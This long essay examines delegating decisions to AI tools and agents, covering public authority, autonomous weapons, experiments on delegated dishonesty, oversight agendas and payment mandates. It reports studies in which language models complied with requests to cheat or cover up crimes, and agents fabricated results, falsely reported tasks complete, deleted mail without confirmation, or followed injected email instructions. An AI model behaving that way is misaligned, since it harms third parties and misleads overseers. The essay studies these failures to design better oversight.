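An official who withholds a benefit or detains someone uses power that belongs to the public. Citizens can question officials and vote out the politicians above them, but they cannot do either to a model. On this argument, public decisions should stay with people even if software would get more of them right.

Flint, Michigan, shows both the appeal of this argument and its drawback. The city had a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it went back to having people choose where to dig, and the digs turned up defective pipes far less often. The residents had real power over their city, but some of them probably kept defective pipes for longer as a result of using it.

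The Flint case also suggests that the public can keep control without a person making each decision, since officials who could withdraw the tool were answerable for it the whole time. So the argument supports leaving the choice of tool, and of the policy it applies, to people the public can remove. It supports leaving individual decisions to people only when those officials cannot explain or change what a contractor's software does. Huq shares the worry that machine learning will concentrate power in states and large companies, but he doubts that giving each person a right to a human decision would help much, because scattered individuals find it hard to act together.

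### Killing on a machine's judgment

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. If such a weapon kills a soldier because its sensor readings matched a target profile, opponents say this denies his dignity, because nobody considered whether he should die and the weapon treated him as an object with certain features. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

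Defenders of the dignity argument against autonomous weapons still have to explain why the wrong lies in a machine selecting the target and not in killing people without regard to who they are. Ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody considered. An artillery crew, for example, may know only the coordinates it is firing at. A human decision doesn't guarantee respect either. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. A person would have given the order, but the court held that shooting down the plane would treat people as objects and deprive them of their rights. And if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths for the sake of a form of respect that did those civilians no good.

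The ICRC relies mainly on reasons other than dignity. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not risk hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that such weapons will spread to police forces and armed groups. It would ban weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a bus that carried troops in the morning may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it. These are good reasons for a ban now, but most of them concern weapons that select the wrong targets or spread to forces that would misuse them. If a weapon reliably recognised surrender and stayed with a disciplined army, much of the case against it would again rest on dignity.

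States have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. A draft by a UN expert group would require human judgment and control and prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, but it would not ban targeting people. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Before the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol.

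Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference, which ended on 21 November, instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

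### Choices about one's own life

Part of the value of some choices, such as whether to marry someone, forgive a friend or pursue a vocation, comes from who makes them. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to decide whether she should marry her partner, and she says yes because it told her to. Even if the assistant correctly predicted that they would be happy, her partner would have reason to feel cheated when he found out, because he wanted her to choose him.

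One objection is that people have always let others guide such choices. Families arrange marriages, many of them happy, and trusting a matchmaker is itself a choice. Someone who insists on deciding alone may also choose badly and suffer for years. A less restrictive version of the argument still holds. The woman can listen to the forecast, recognize in it something she already valued in her partner, and marry him for that reason. Somebody in an arranged marriage can also make the match her own by consenting to it. The argument gives the woman a reason to make the final decision herself, but it doesn't justify anyone else in stopping her from delegating it.

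### Who sets the purpose

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that, as a general rule, people can delegate execution, checking and routine decisions but must keep the authority to set and revise the purposes a system serves. Their term "anchor" means a point where trusted information, or a standard people have authorised, enters the system from outside.

People have reason to keep some judgments because an AI system's own records can't always show whether it has drifted from its goal. If two runs leave identical records but the system drifted in only one of them, a monitor that reads only the records must judge both runs the same way, so it gets one wrong. Similarly, a citation looks the same on the page whether or not the paper exists, and only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

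No general method can determine in advance, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such a method would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Some checks must therefore happen while the system runs. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. To guarantee a probability of at least *τ*, a run between checks can have at most ln *τ* / ln *p* steps, rounded down. For example, if *p* is 0.95 and *τ* is 0.5, the limit is 13 steps.

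A database, a sensor or validated software can supply the outside information, so the checking doesn't require a person. The mathematics therefore supports the design rule that a system sometimes needs a reference from outside its own records.

Li and colleagues consider only systems that serve human purposes, and they define the goal as the standard that an authorised person or institution has set. It follows almost by definition that people keep the authority to change the goal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that who may revise a goal is a normative question, and they leave society to judge whether the standard is legitimate. A company could authorise a cruel dismissal policy and still satisfy the framework. To turn the rule into a moral claim, one would have to add something like the argument about public power, that people who live under a policy must be able to question whoever sets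 it.

The proposal also depends on distinguishing routine decisions from decisions about purposes, which is not always easy. A bank that lets a tool choose the cut-off for loans may think it has delegated only a calculation, but it has also delegated how much risk to take and whom to exclude. For the most consequential decisions, such as medical sign-off and court judgments, Li and colleagues call for a final human signature where the governing rules require an answerable person. This leaves open which decisions should have such a rule.

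### Testing four decisions

The arguments suggest four questions about any decision. Can someone undo it before it does serious harm? Is it likely to depend on facts that nobody listed in advance? Is the affected person entitled to reasons and a reply? Is it an exercise of public authority?

A person should decide beforehand if most of the harm could not be undone and either unlisted facts matter or the affected person has a claim to reasons. If the harm can be undone, affected people need only be able to reach a person afterwards. When a public authority uses the tool, officials whom the public can remove must also control the policy and be able to withdraw the tool.

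| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Do unlisted facts matter? | Claim to reasons? | Public authority? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting email | Usually | Seldom | Seldom | No | The tool |
| Refusing a loan | Mostly, if quickly | Sometimes | Yes | Only for a public lender | The tool, with a person who can reverse it |
| Dismissing a worker | Only in part | Often | Yes | Only for a public employer | A person, beforehand |
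| Ending life support | No | Often | Yes | In a public hospital | A person, beforehand |

A person can let a tool sort her email because she can move a misplaced message back. She might still sort messages from her lawyer or her child's school herself, since a missed deadline can be harder to fix.

A rule like the one in *AllotNet* would require a person to confirm every refused loan, which is probably too strict. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the two working alone. Routine review could therefore replace good decisions with bad ones, and a loan the borrower cannot repay also does harm. It makes more sense for the tool to refuse provisionally and for a person to examine any new facts the applicant supplies. If the applicant is about to lose a house, this review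 has to happen within days.

Reinstating a dismissed worker, like restoring the courier's account, undoes only part of the harm, and the worker may also lose standing among colleagues. Someone who is avoiding work and someone who is nursing a dying parent may have the same attendance record, so a manager should hear from the worker before deciding. Huq would also rule out machine evaluation of employees wherever there is no good measure of how well they do the job. But managers do hold grudges, and a company could use software to check whether a manager has treated similar cases differently.

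In decisions about life support, a tool may well predict a patient's chance of survival better than her doctors can, but that does not settle whether she would want to live in the condition it predicts. If she can no longer say, the people closest to her have to speak for her, and they may be wrong about what she wanted. If another tool could predict her wishes more accurately than her family can, her family and doctors would have a strong reason to consult it, and might wrong her by ignoring it. They should still make the decision themselves, because the prediction could miss something that only a person who knew her would notice, and nobody could correct the mistake after her death.

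## How delegating changes what people are willing to ask for

When people delegate a decision to a tool, the form of the instruction can change what they are willing to ask for. Suppose a manager at the courier platform wants to spend less on refunds. She could write a rule that refuses every third claim, but then she would have to know what she was doing. Or she could tell an AI agent to cut refund costs by a fifth. If the agent meets the target by turning down honest customers, she gets the saving and can tell others, and perhaps even herself, that she never asked for that.

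In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) explain this through people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest, which often leads them to pass up a dishonest gain. Giving an instruction that leaves the method open weakens that reluctance. A human assistant may also refuse a dishonest request out of conscience, which a machine lacks. They cite a real ride-hailing algorithm, set to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate in order to create an artificial shortage and push up fares. They tested their explanation in 13 experiments.

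### Reporting a die roll for money

In the basic task, participants all saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. The first study randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

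| Who reported | What the participant had to specify | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | The number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | A point on a seven-notch dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

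In a second study, with 801 people, delegation was voluntary. About half of those who could delegate did so, and they were honest at almost the same rates as in the first study. The vaguer methods did not attract more people, contrary to the researchers' expectations. There is little sign that people sought out the dial to cheat, though they cheated more once they had it.

The 15% figure is close to what chance would produce. Only the extreme "accuracy" setting counted as honest, so someone who turned the dial at random had a one in seven chance, about 14%, of choosing it. But confusion about the dial can't fully explain the result. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the full, according to a press release with the same title as the paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. Random turning would have put only a sixth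 of them there. The result also held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the points reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Vagueness doesn't explain everything either. Honesty still fell from 95% to 75% when participants wrote explicit rules, where any lie had to be stated in full ("if the die shows 1, report 6"). The researchers had not anticipated this. Writing a lie once, as a policy, may be easier than telling it ten times, but the experiment can't show whether that is the reason. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern in the answers, so the moral cost at the centre of their explanation is inferred from what people did.

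### Hints in plain language

Participants in the first two studies could not set a dial for a human assistant, so those studies can't separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of giving a vague instruction. The third study comes closer to separating them. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot, and then said which numbers they had wanted reported. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions were requests to cheat, roughly the same share as with written rules. These requests were not clearly more common for the chatbot than for the human agent.

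This suggests that how people give an instruction matters more than whether they give it to a machine. A sales director who tells her staff to hit a number without saying how is giving much the same instruction as someone using the dial.

People can hint at what they want when they give instructions in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." Such hints may be more obvious than their writers hope. Independent readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, while the writers classed 25% that way. Some readers were probably too suspicious, and some writers may not have admitted what they wanted.

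### Whether the agent goes along with it

The researchers then recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them a bonus of up to 50 cents for matching what the instruction's writer wanted. When an instruction asked for full cheating, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The difference remained when each kind of agent received instructions written for the other. In a further test of four models, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

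Köbis and colleagues tried to reduce this cheating with three messages. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting "under any circumstances". They placed each message either in the system prompt, which the deployer writes and users normally don't see, or at the end of the user's own request. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other three mostly stopped only when the prohibition came at the end of the user's request. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that sentence, so a deployer would have to append it automatically and would have to know beforehand which kind of cheating to forbid.

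#### A version with taxes

The die-roll task has no visible victim, so the researchers repeated the study with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then wrote instructions for reporting their income, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time they wanted a chatbot to underreport slightly more than a human agent, declaring 82.9% of their income on average compared with 85.0%. Independent readers couldn't detect this difference in the wording of the instructions. The analysis covered 695 people, after the researchers excluded 257 whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

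Human agents complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 complied with 61%. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues also report that 35% of both human and GPT-4 agents declared everything in spite of the request. People often compromised by declaring part of the income (39%), which GPT-4 seldom did (4%). So GPT-4 was no less likely than a person to refuse outright when the request was recognisably tax evasion, but when it didn't refuse, it usually complied in full.

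#### Newer models

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and their compliance rates are a poor guide to those of current models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models instructed to protect a company's profits, in a scenario where that meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. A single scenario, which the researchers first tried out on Gemini 2.5 Flash, is weak evidence of how often models would do this in a real company, but the results show that models differ widely.

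The result for Claude Sonnet 3.5 is the most instructive because a version of the same model carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. Evidently, a model that refuses to help hide a violent crime may still help with petty fraud. Most of what delegators are tempted to ask for, such as rejecting a few honest refund claims, is closer to petty fraud.

Agents also deceive people without being nudged to. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed at results, made up files or swapped in other sources, and prompts meant to prevent this helped only a little. This makes a vague instruction even more convenient. If the refund agent invents grounds for rejecting claims, the manager can truthfully say that agents sometimes do this, and nobody can tell from the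 rejections alone whether she wanted them.

### Whom people punish

Experiments on delegation between people suggest that an intermediary can protect the delegator from others as well as from her own conscience. Many use a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say.

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much to share or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. People tended to hire the agents who gave least. In one of the die-roll experiments, participants who could pick an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people. By picking an agent this way, a delegator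 conveys what they want without giving any instructions.

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes an experiment in which one player could choose a fair division of money, choose a division that favoured himself and a second player over two recipients, or let the second player decide. The recipients could then punish either player. When the first player delegated, the recipients placed more of the responsibility on the second, and the prospect of this was a strong motive to delegate. Both players earned the same amount, so a first player who delegated could guess that the second might choose the unfair division.

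Delegating can reduce punishment even when the intermediary has no real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that selfish dictators who acted through someone unable to make the outcome fair were punished less than those who acted directly. The powerless intermediary received more punishment if he had to choose between two unfair outcomes, but not if he could only trigger a random draw. Recipients seem to have blamed him for appearing to choose. An AI agent that explains its decisions fluently also appears to choose, so people might blame it in the same way, but this is a guess.

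Two experiments limit the conclusion. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the decision maker made the choice and sent a spokesperson to announce it. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for unfair decisions. In Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal's *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (2020), people chose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did, so selfish people don't always need someone else to take the blame.

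It is unclear whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame as well as delegating to a person does. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) doesn't settle this because it concerns advice, which leaves the choice with the person. In the games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated an average of 41% of their decisions to a language model when others couldn't see that they had. People who knew they were playing with the model were about as generous when the other player had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random. Delegating did not in itself seem to provoke retaliation, but this does not show whom people would blame for an unfair result.

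### How far the laboratory results carry

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating at dice. Larger sums would increase both the temptation to cheat and the fear of exposure, so it is hard to say whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low. Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, which gives some reason to think the results apply outside the laboratory. But their participants were all in the United States, worked online and never dealt with each other again.

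The missing relationship matters most for the comparison between human and machine agents. The people who refused to cheat gave up a few cents, but an employee who refuses a manager may lose a promotion or a job. Employees might therefore go along with dishonest requests much more often than 42% of the time, and the gap between people and machines could be much smaller in an office than in these studies.

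Delegation can also make people behave better. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using a game in which a group must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The incentives in that game differ from those of the manager who refuses honest refund claims. A player who holds back endangers himself as well as the group, while the manager risks much less because most of the loss falls on her customers.

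### Instructions that show what their author wanted

The manager's intention stays visible if she specifies in her instruction what the agent should do when honesty and profit conflict. She could tell it to cut refund costs by catching duplicate claims, but to pay every claim that includes a photo of the wrong meal, even if it misses the target. If she would rather turn those customers away, she has to write that down, where a colleague or regulator could read it.

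A quarter of the participants who had to write explicit rules still wrote dishonest ones. But their rules recorded exactly what they wanted, whereas someone who sets a dial towards profit can say she expected honest profits. Choosing training data or a particular agent can also express an intention, so a company should record these choices and the reasons for them along with the written instructions.

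Stating the limits may also affect what the agent does. Szymczak (2026) found that human agents were guided by the terms of their contracts in how they treated third parties, even though nobody could enforce those terms. The guardrail tests suggest something similar for language models, since a specific prohibition worked better than a reminder about integrity.

Companies could also make it easy not to delegate. After trying a task both ways, 74% of participants in the language studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. That option doesn't help a manager with thousands of refund claims, and writing a rule for every possible claim would defeat most of the purpose of using an agent. She can leave the routine method to the agent, as long as she decides herself which customers it may disappoint to reach the target.

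## Setting purposes and limits before the tool acts

A manager who decides in advance which customers a refund agent may refuse is still using her own judgment, but earlier. If the agent is busy, she has little choice but to decide in advance. If the research leader's mail agent handles 40 items an hour and she spends a minute checking each one, checking takes up two-thirds of her working time, and she gains little by delegating the mail.

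She could check totals instead, such as how many messages with attachments the agent sent this week. But Baum and colleagues point out that this comes too late for harm that builds up gradually. Each time the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript, the recipient may have a good reason to see it. But by the time the leader sees the weekly count, half a dozen such messages may have spread confidential work more widely than she would ever have allowed.

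### What remains of supervision

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who worked on remotely operated undersea machines in the 1970s, divided a supervisor's job into five functions. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors what the computer does, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result.

Monitoring is the part of supervision that suffers most when an AI agent does the work. People monitor even simpler machines poorly, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Watching an agent closely enough to catch every error also uses up the time the agent saves. Intervention depends on monitoring, so it remains practical mainly where the agent or other software alerts a person. Supervisors can still plan, teach and learn, because they do these things before and after the agent's work. Baum and colleagues propose that supervisors put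 most of their effort into these tasks, an approach they call anticipatory oversight. They intend it to complement intervention during the work, not to replace it.

Managers have long supervised people this way. The management theorist Peter Drucker held that a manager who delegates a complex task should set goals and constraints, stay out of the work, and assess the results. But human subordinates absorb unwritten expectations from training and colleagues. A manager can also ask subordinates whether they understand why something matters. A language model may answer that question well too, but the conversation may not change how it behaves later. The delegator therefore has to write down much of what a human assistant would pick up.

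### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues divide the normative agenda, their name for these written terms, into four kinds of material. For the mail agent it might look like this:

- **Purposes.** The agent should answer routine mail and protect the leader's time, and students come before journalists if the two compete.
- **Boundaries.** It may decline meetings, but it may not send unpublished work outside the group.
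- **Considerations.** Where no rule settles a case, it should give weight to certain values and commitments, such as the leader's duty to supervise her students.
- **Triggers for asking.** It must hand a decision back if the request is of an unfamiliar kind, if the stakes are high, if it is unsure, or if a pattern is drifting, such as a growing share of declined supervision meetings.

Much of this comes from the leader's roles, even if she forgets to mention it. Her roles can also conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, so the agenda has to rank them or tell the agent to ask her. The agenda should give reasons as well as rules, because reasons help the agent recognize exceptions. If the leader normally ignores unsolicited messages from journalists, an agent given only that rule would turn away an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper,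 even though she would want to answer him.

Once the agent is running, it chooses its own steps, so something has to keep it within these terms. Developers can train it to respect them, build restrictions into it, or put barriers around it. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, favour outside enforcement, in which a developer would declare an application's permitted behaviour in advance, including the points where it must pause for a person. Separate software would then enforce the declaration without relying on any agent's self-restraint. The deletions from Summer Yue's inbox show why outside enforcement matters. Her instruction to confirm before acting was only a message to the agent, and nothing outside the agent stopped it from deleting.

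Afterwards the leader reviews what the agent did. She may realize from the meetings it declined that she cares more about supervision than she had written down, or find that the agent had to choose between two considerations she had never ranked. Students and collaborators may object for reasons she had not considered. She then revises the agenda, and the new version must reach the agent before its next round of work. Baum and colleagues recommend doing this at several intervals, from a quick look after each stretch of work to a broader rewrite when the leader's role changes. She can also test a draft on a simulated agent before giving it to the real one.

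All this takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and Baum and colleagues concede that a person without support will fail at it. The effort is most likely to be worthwhile when an agent does similar work for months. Writing the agenda for a task that lasts a single afternoon could take longer than the task itself.

### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues sort failures by the stage at which they arise. The examples here apply their scheme to the rule about manuscripts.

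| Failure | Example | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never mentions unpublished work | The leader |
| Translation | She writes the rule, but the product cannot pass it on to the agent in a usable form | The developer |
| Compliance | The agent has the rule and forwards the manuscript anyway | The developer |
| Inspection | The logs show six forwarded manuscripts and she does not read them | The leader, or the developer if the logs are unreadable |

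She may owe her colleague an answer even if none of these occurred, since strict answerability does not depend on fault.

The boundary between specification and translation is likely to cause the most disputes. Suppose the leader wrote "be careful with confidential files." She will say that the agent failed to take in a clear instruction, and the developer will say that the instruction was too vague. Under the scheme, the failure is hers if the product could have held a fuller agenda and she did not write one. That test is fair, but it requires someone independent to be able to examine the product, and Baum and colleagues admit that translation and compliance failures can look like an ordinary malfunction with no clear culprit. The inspector also has to check the mailbox and not just the agent's summary, because in a live test of deployed agents that they cite, agents reported tasks as complete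 when the underlying system showed otherwise.

### Turning limits into checks

A plain-language agenda constrains an agent only as far as the agent follows it. Other software can enforce a limit only if the limit is in a form that software can check. Ordinary permissions are not specific enough for this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives the example of a permission to send email, which usually specifies neither the recipient nor the purpose. The review describes a narrower "authorization envelope" that lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time allowed, and how far the agent may delegate in turn. Software outside the model would check every action against these limits and treat the model's choice of action only as a proposal.

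Payments offer a worked-out example, and one with money already at stake. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, relays a statement by Meta that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, authorises such purchases with *payment mandates*, which are signed digital documents that cover only the part of a mandate concerned with buying. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* and the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the user's absence works like this:

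1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user confirms this, for instance with a fingerprint.
2. The user signs an *open* mandate that sets conditions for the purchase. No language model may run the screen on which this happens.
3. The agent finds a suitable offer and signs a *closed* mandate for that exact order.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the conditions, using ordinary code instead of a language model.
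5. They issue signed receipts, which, together with the mandates, can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example of an open mandate that allows a payment of up to $200 to one seller and expires after an hour. The agent signs for a $199 order thirteen seconds after the mandate begins.

**Scope and budget.** The user can restrict the sellers, the price of each purchase, the dates and the number of purchases. A budget for several purchases is harder to enforce, because whoever checks it must add up what the agent has already spent. If two orders arrive at once, each may seem to fit within what is left, even if together they exceed it. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, would solve this by setting money aside before each action, in a single record that cannot exceed the budget. It would also count a payment as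 spent whenever it might have gone through.

**Expiry and revocation.** AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. Its specification doesn't describe a procedure for withdrawing a mandate early, so a short expiry limits the damage if the user changes their mind. Revoking authority mid-task requires a system that checks before each action that the authority is still valid. Surapani and colleagues propose revoking it when the task ends, someone cancels it, credentials leak, the model changes or the agent behaves abnormally. The IETF draft extends revocation to authority that the agent has passed to others and includes an optional freeze on new actions.

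According to AP2's documentation, its signed records are meant to supply evidence about whether the user, the developer, the merchant or the payment companies are accountable for a mistaken purchase, but not to settle the question. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a similar framework, which links the user's identity, instructions and the resulting action in a tamper-resistant record. Such a record can show that a user approved a $200 limit, but not that she understood what she was approving.

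These arrangements are unfinished. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google and Mastercard gave their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, to develop further. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks did not routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorised. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, was still developing a way for them to see that information.

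### Why one consent screen is not enough

A single consent screen at the start is usually not enough, because the user can't foresee what the agent will do and circumstances may change afterwards. Someone who asks an agent to "triage these tickets" states a goal, and the agent works out the individual operations later.

The agent's powers can also grow. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments without anyone changing its code. They argue that each new tool should require fresh approval or a narrower scope. An agent that hands part of its job to another agent should pass on only the authority that part needs. If the second agent only has to summarise files, for example, it does not need permission to edit them.

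Outsiders can misuse permission that a user genuinely gave. If an email contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them, it uses the user's permission for the sender's purpose. Permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading private files and sending messages, can also be dangerous together. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

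Even a small amendment can change what the user agreed to. The payments company Dakota explains in its documentation that if each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee raises the total the agent can spend, even though no approved amount has changed. Dakota therefore requires an overall spending limit whenever someone adds a payee.

Because of these changes, a person has to step in again at particular moments. AP2, for example, lets a merchant who is unsure what the user wants bring her back to confirm. Asking about everything would wear people out, so the mandate has to specify when to ask.

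### A mandate for team travel

Suppose an office manager in Montreal wants an agent to book flights and hotel rooms for eight colleagues who are going to a conference in Lisbon. She expects to pay about $900 for each flight and $800 for each room. Her mandate might look like this:

| Part | What she writes | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Everyone arrives the evening before, reasonably rested and at a fair price | The agent's judgment |
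| Scope | Economy flights and standard rooms, from four named sellers | Payment software for the sellers; order checks for the rest |
| Spending | At most $1,200 a purchase, 16 purchases and $14,000 in total | Payment software with a running total |
| Expiry | Two weeks before the conference | Payment software |
| Considerations | Prefer direct flights if they cost little more; share personal details only where a booking needs them | The agent's judgment, then inspection |
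| Triggers for asking | Any purchase over $1,000; more than one connection; a conflict between price and rest | Software for the price and connections; the agent has to notice the conflict |
| Revocation | She or the finance department can suspend the agent | A check before each purchase |

The total matters because 16 purchases at the individual limit would cost $19,200. Most of the other money rules are equally easy to check, but "reasonably rested" is not. Verifiable Intent similarly separates limits that software can enforce, such as amount and merchant, from descriptive fields such as brand and colour. AP2 lets people add new kinds of limit, but each needs an algorithm to evaluate it. An algorithm can reject a flight that leaves before 6 am, but it would be hard to write one that decides whether an itinerary is bearable for someone with a bad back.

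For the seventh colleague, the agent finds a non-refundable $780 ticket with one connection, in Newark. The price is within the limit, the seller is on the list, and he would arrive on time, so the agent buys it without asking. But he holds an Indian passport and has no US visa, which he would need even to change planes, and the manager did not mention visas in the mandate.

She failed to specify something the trip required, but how much she is to blame depends on whether she knew about his passport or should have asked. If she had written that the agent must check transit rules and the booking product had dropped that line, the developer would be responsible. It also matters how often she reviews the bookings. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, checking every evening could save the fare, while a review at the end of the month would be too late.

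She could revise the mandate so that the agent avoids US connections for this colleague. A more general rule, requiring the agent to confirm each traveller's right to pass through every country on the route, would protect the others too. But the agent would then need everyone's nationality and visa status, and she had wanted to share as little personal information as possible. The failed purchase revealed this conflict, and she now has to settle it.

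### What nobody wrote down

The Newark ticket illustrates the general objection that people cannot write down their values completely. Baum and colleagues accept this, assuming that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another, so no list of rules could cover everything. They reply that an agenda needs to be explicit but not complete, because inspection adds to it over time and triggers send some unforeseen cases to a person.

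A trigger can work even if it doesn't specify the value at stake. If the manager had told the agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable, it would have stopped before buying the Newark ticket, even though nobody had thought of visas. Triggers based on the consequences of a mistake are therefore better at catching unforeseen problems than triggers based on its likely cause.

These triggers still cover only part of the remainder. Many cheap fares are non-refundable, so this trigger might fire for most of the team, and by the seventh request the manager may approve without reading. She might also not know about her colleague's passport, in which case the question should have gone to him. Triggers that rely on the agent to detect something unusual are weaker still. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but had difficulty picking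 out the morally relevant facts from a noisy context. Newer models may do better, and one might look up the US transit rules unprompted, but someone would still have to tell it which passport a traveller holds.

Baum and colleagues describe a duty not to deploy an agent that nobody can oversee. For high-risk work, this duty applies until the agent can take in such an agenda, leave a record that people can inspect, and respond to revisions. They think the evidence from deployed agents suggests that agents do not yet meet these conditions. This standard would be too strict for booking travel, because the company can absorb the cost of a wasted ticket. It is more reasonable for an agent that can dismiss workers, because the manager might discover what she had left out only after someone has lost a job.

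## Approval by a person before an action goes ahead

Asking the office manager for approval would have saved the Newark fare only if she had read the request, recognised the visa problem and felt free to refuse. If she had approved it out of habit, the company would still have lost the money, and its records would show that a person had checked the purchase.

### What an approver needs

According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a person can reliably reduce the risks of a system only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that her decision changes what happens, which it doesn't if her stop button is broken. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. She needs self-control, which she may lack if she is too tired or bored to concentrate.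 And her intentions have to fit the role, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues treat all four as matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context.

Time and competence, though not on this list, affect whether someone can meet its conditions. An approver with three seconds to answer can't find out much, and one who has only an instant to refuse has no real power to do so. A competent approver is more likely to know what to look for.

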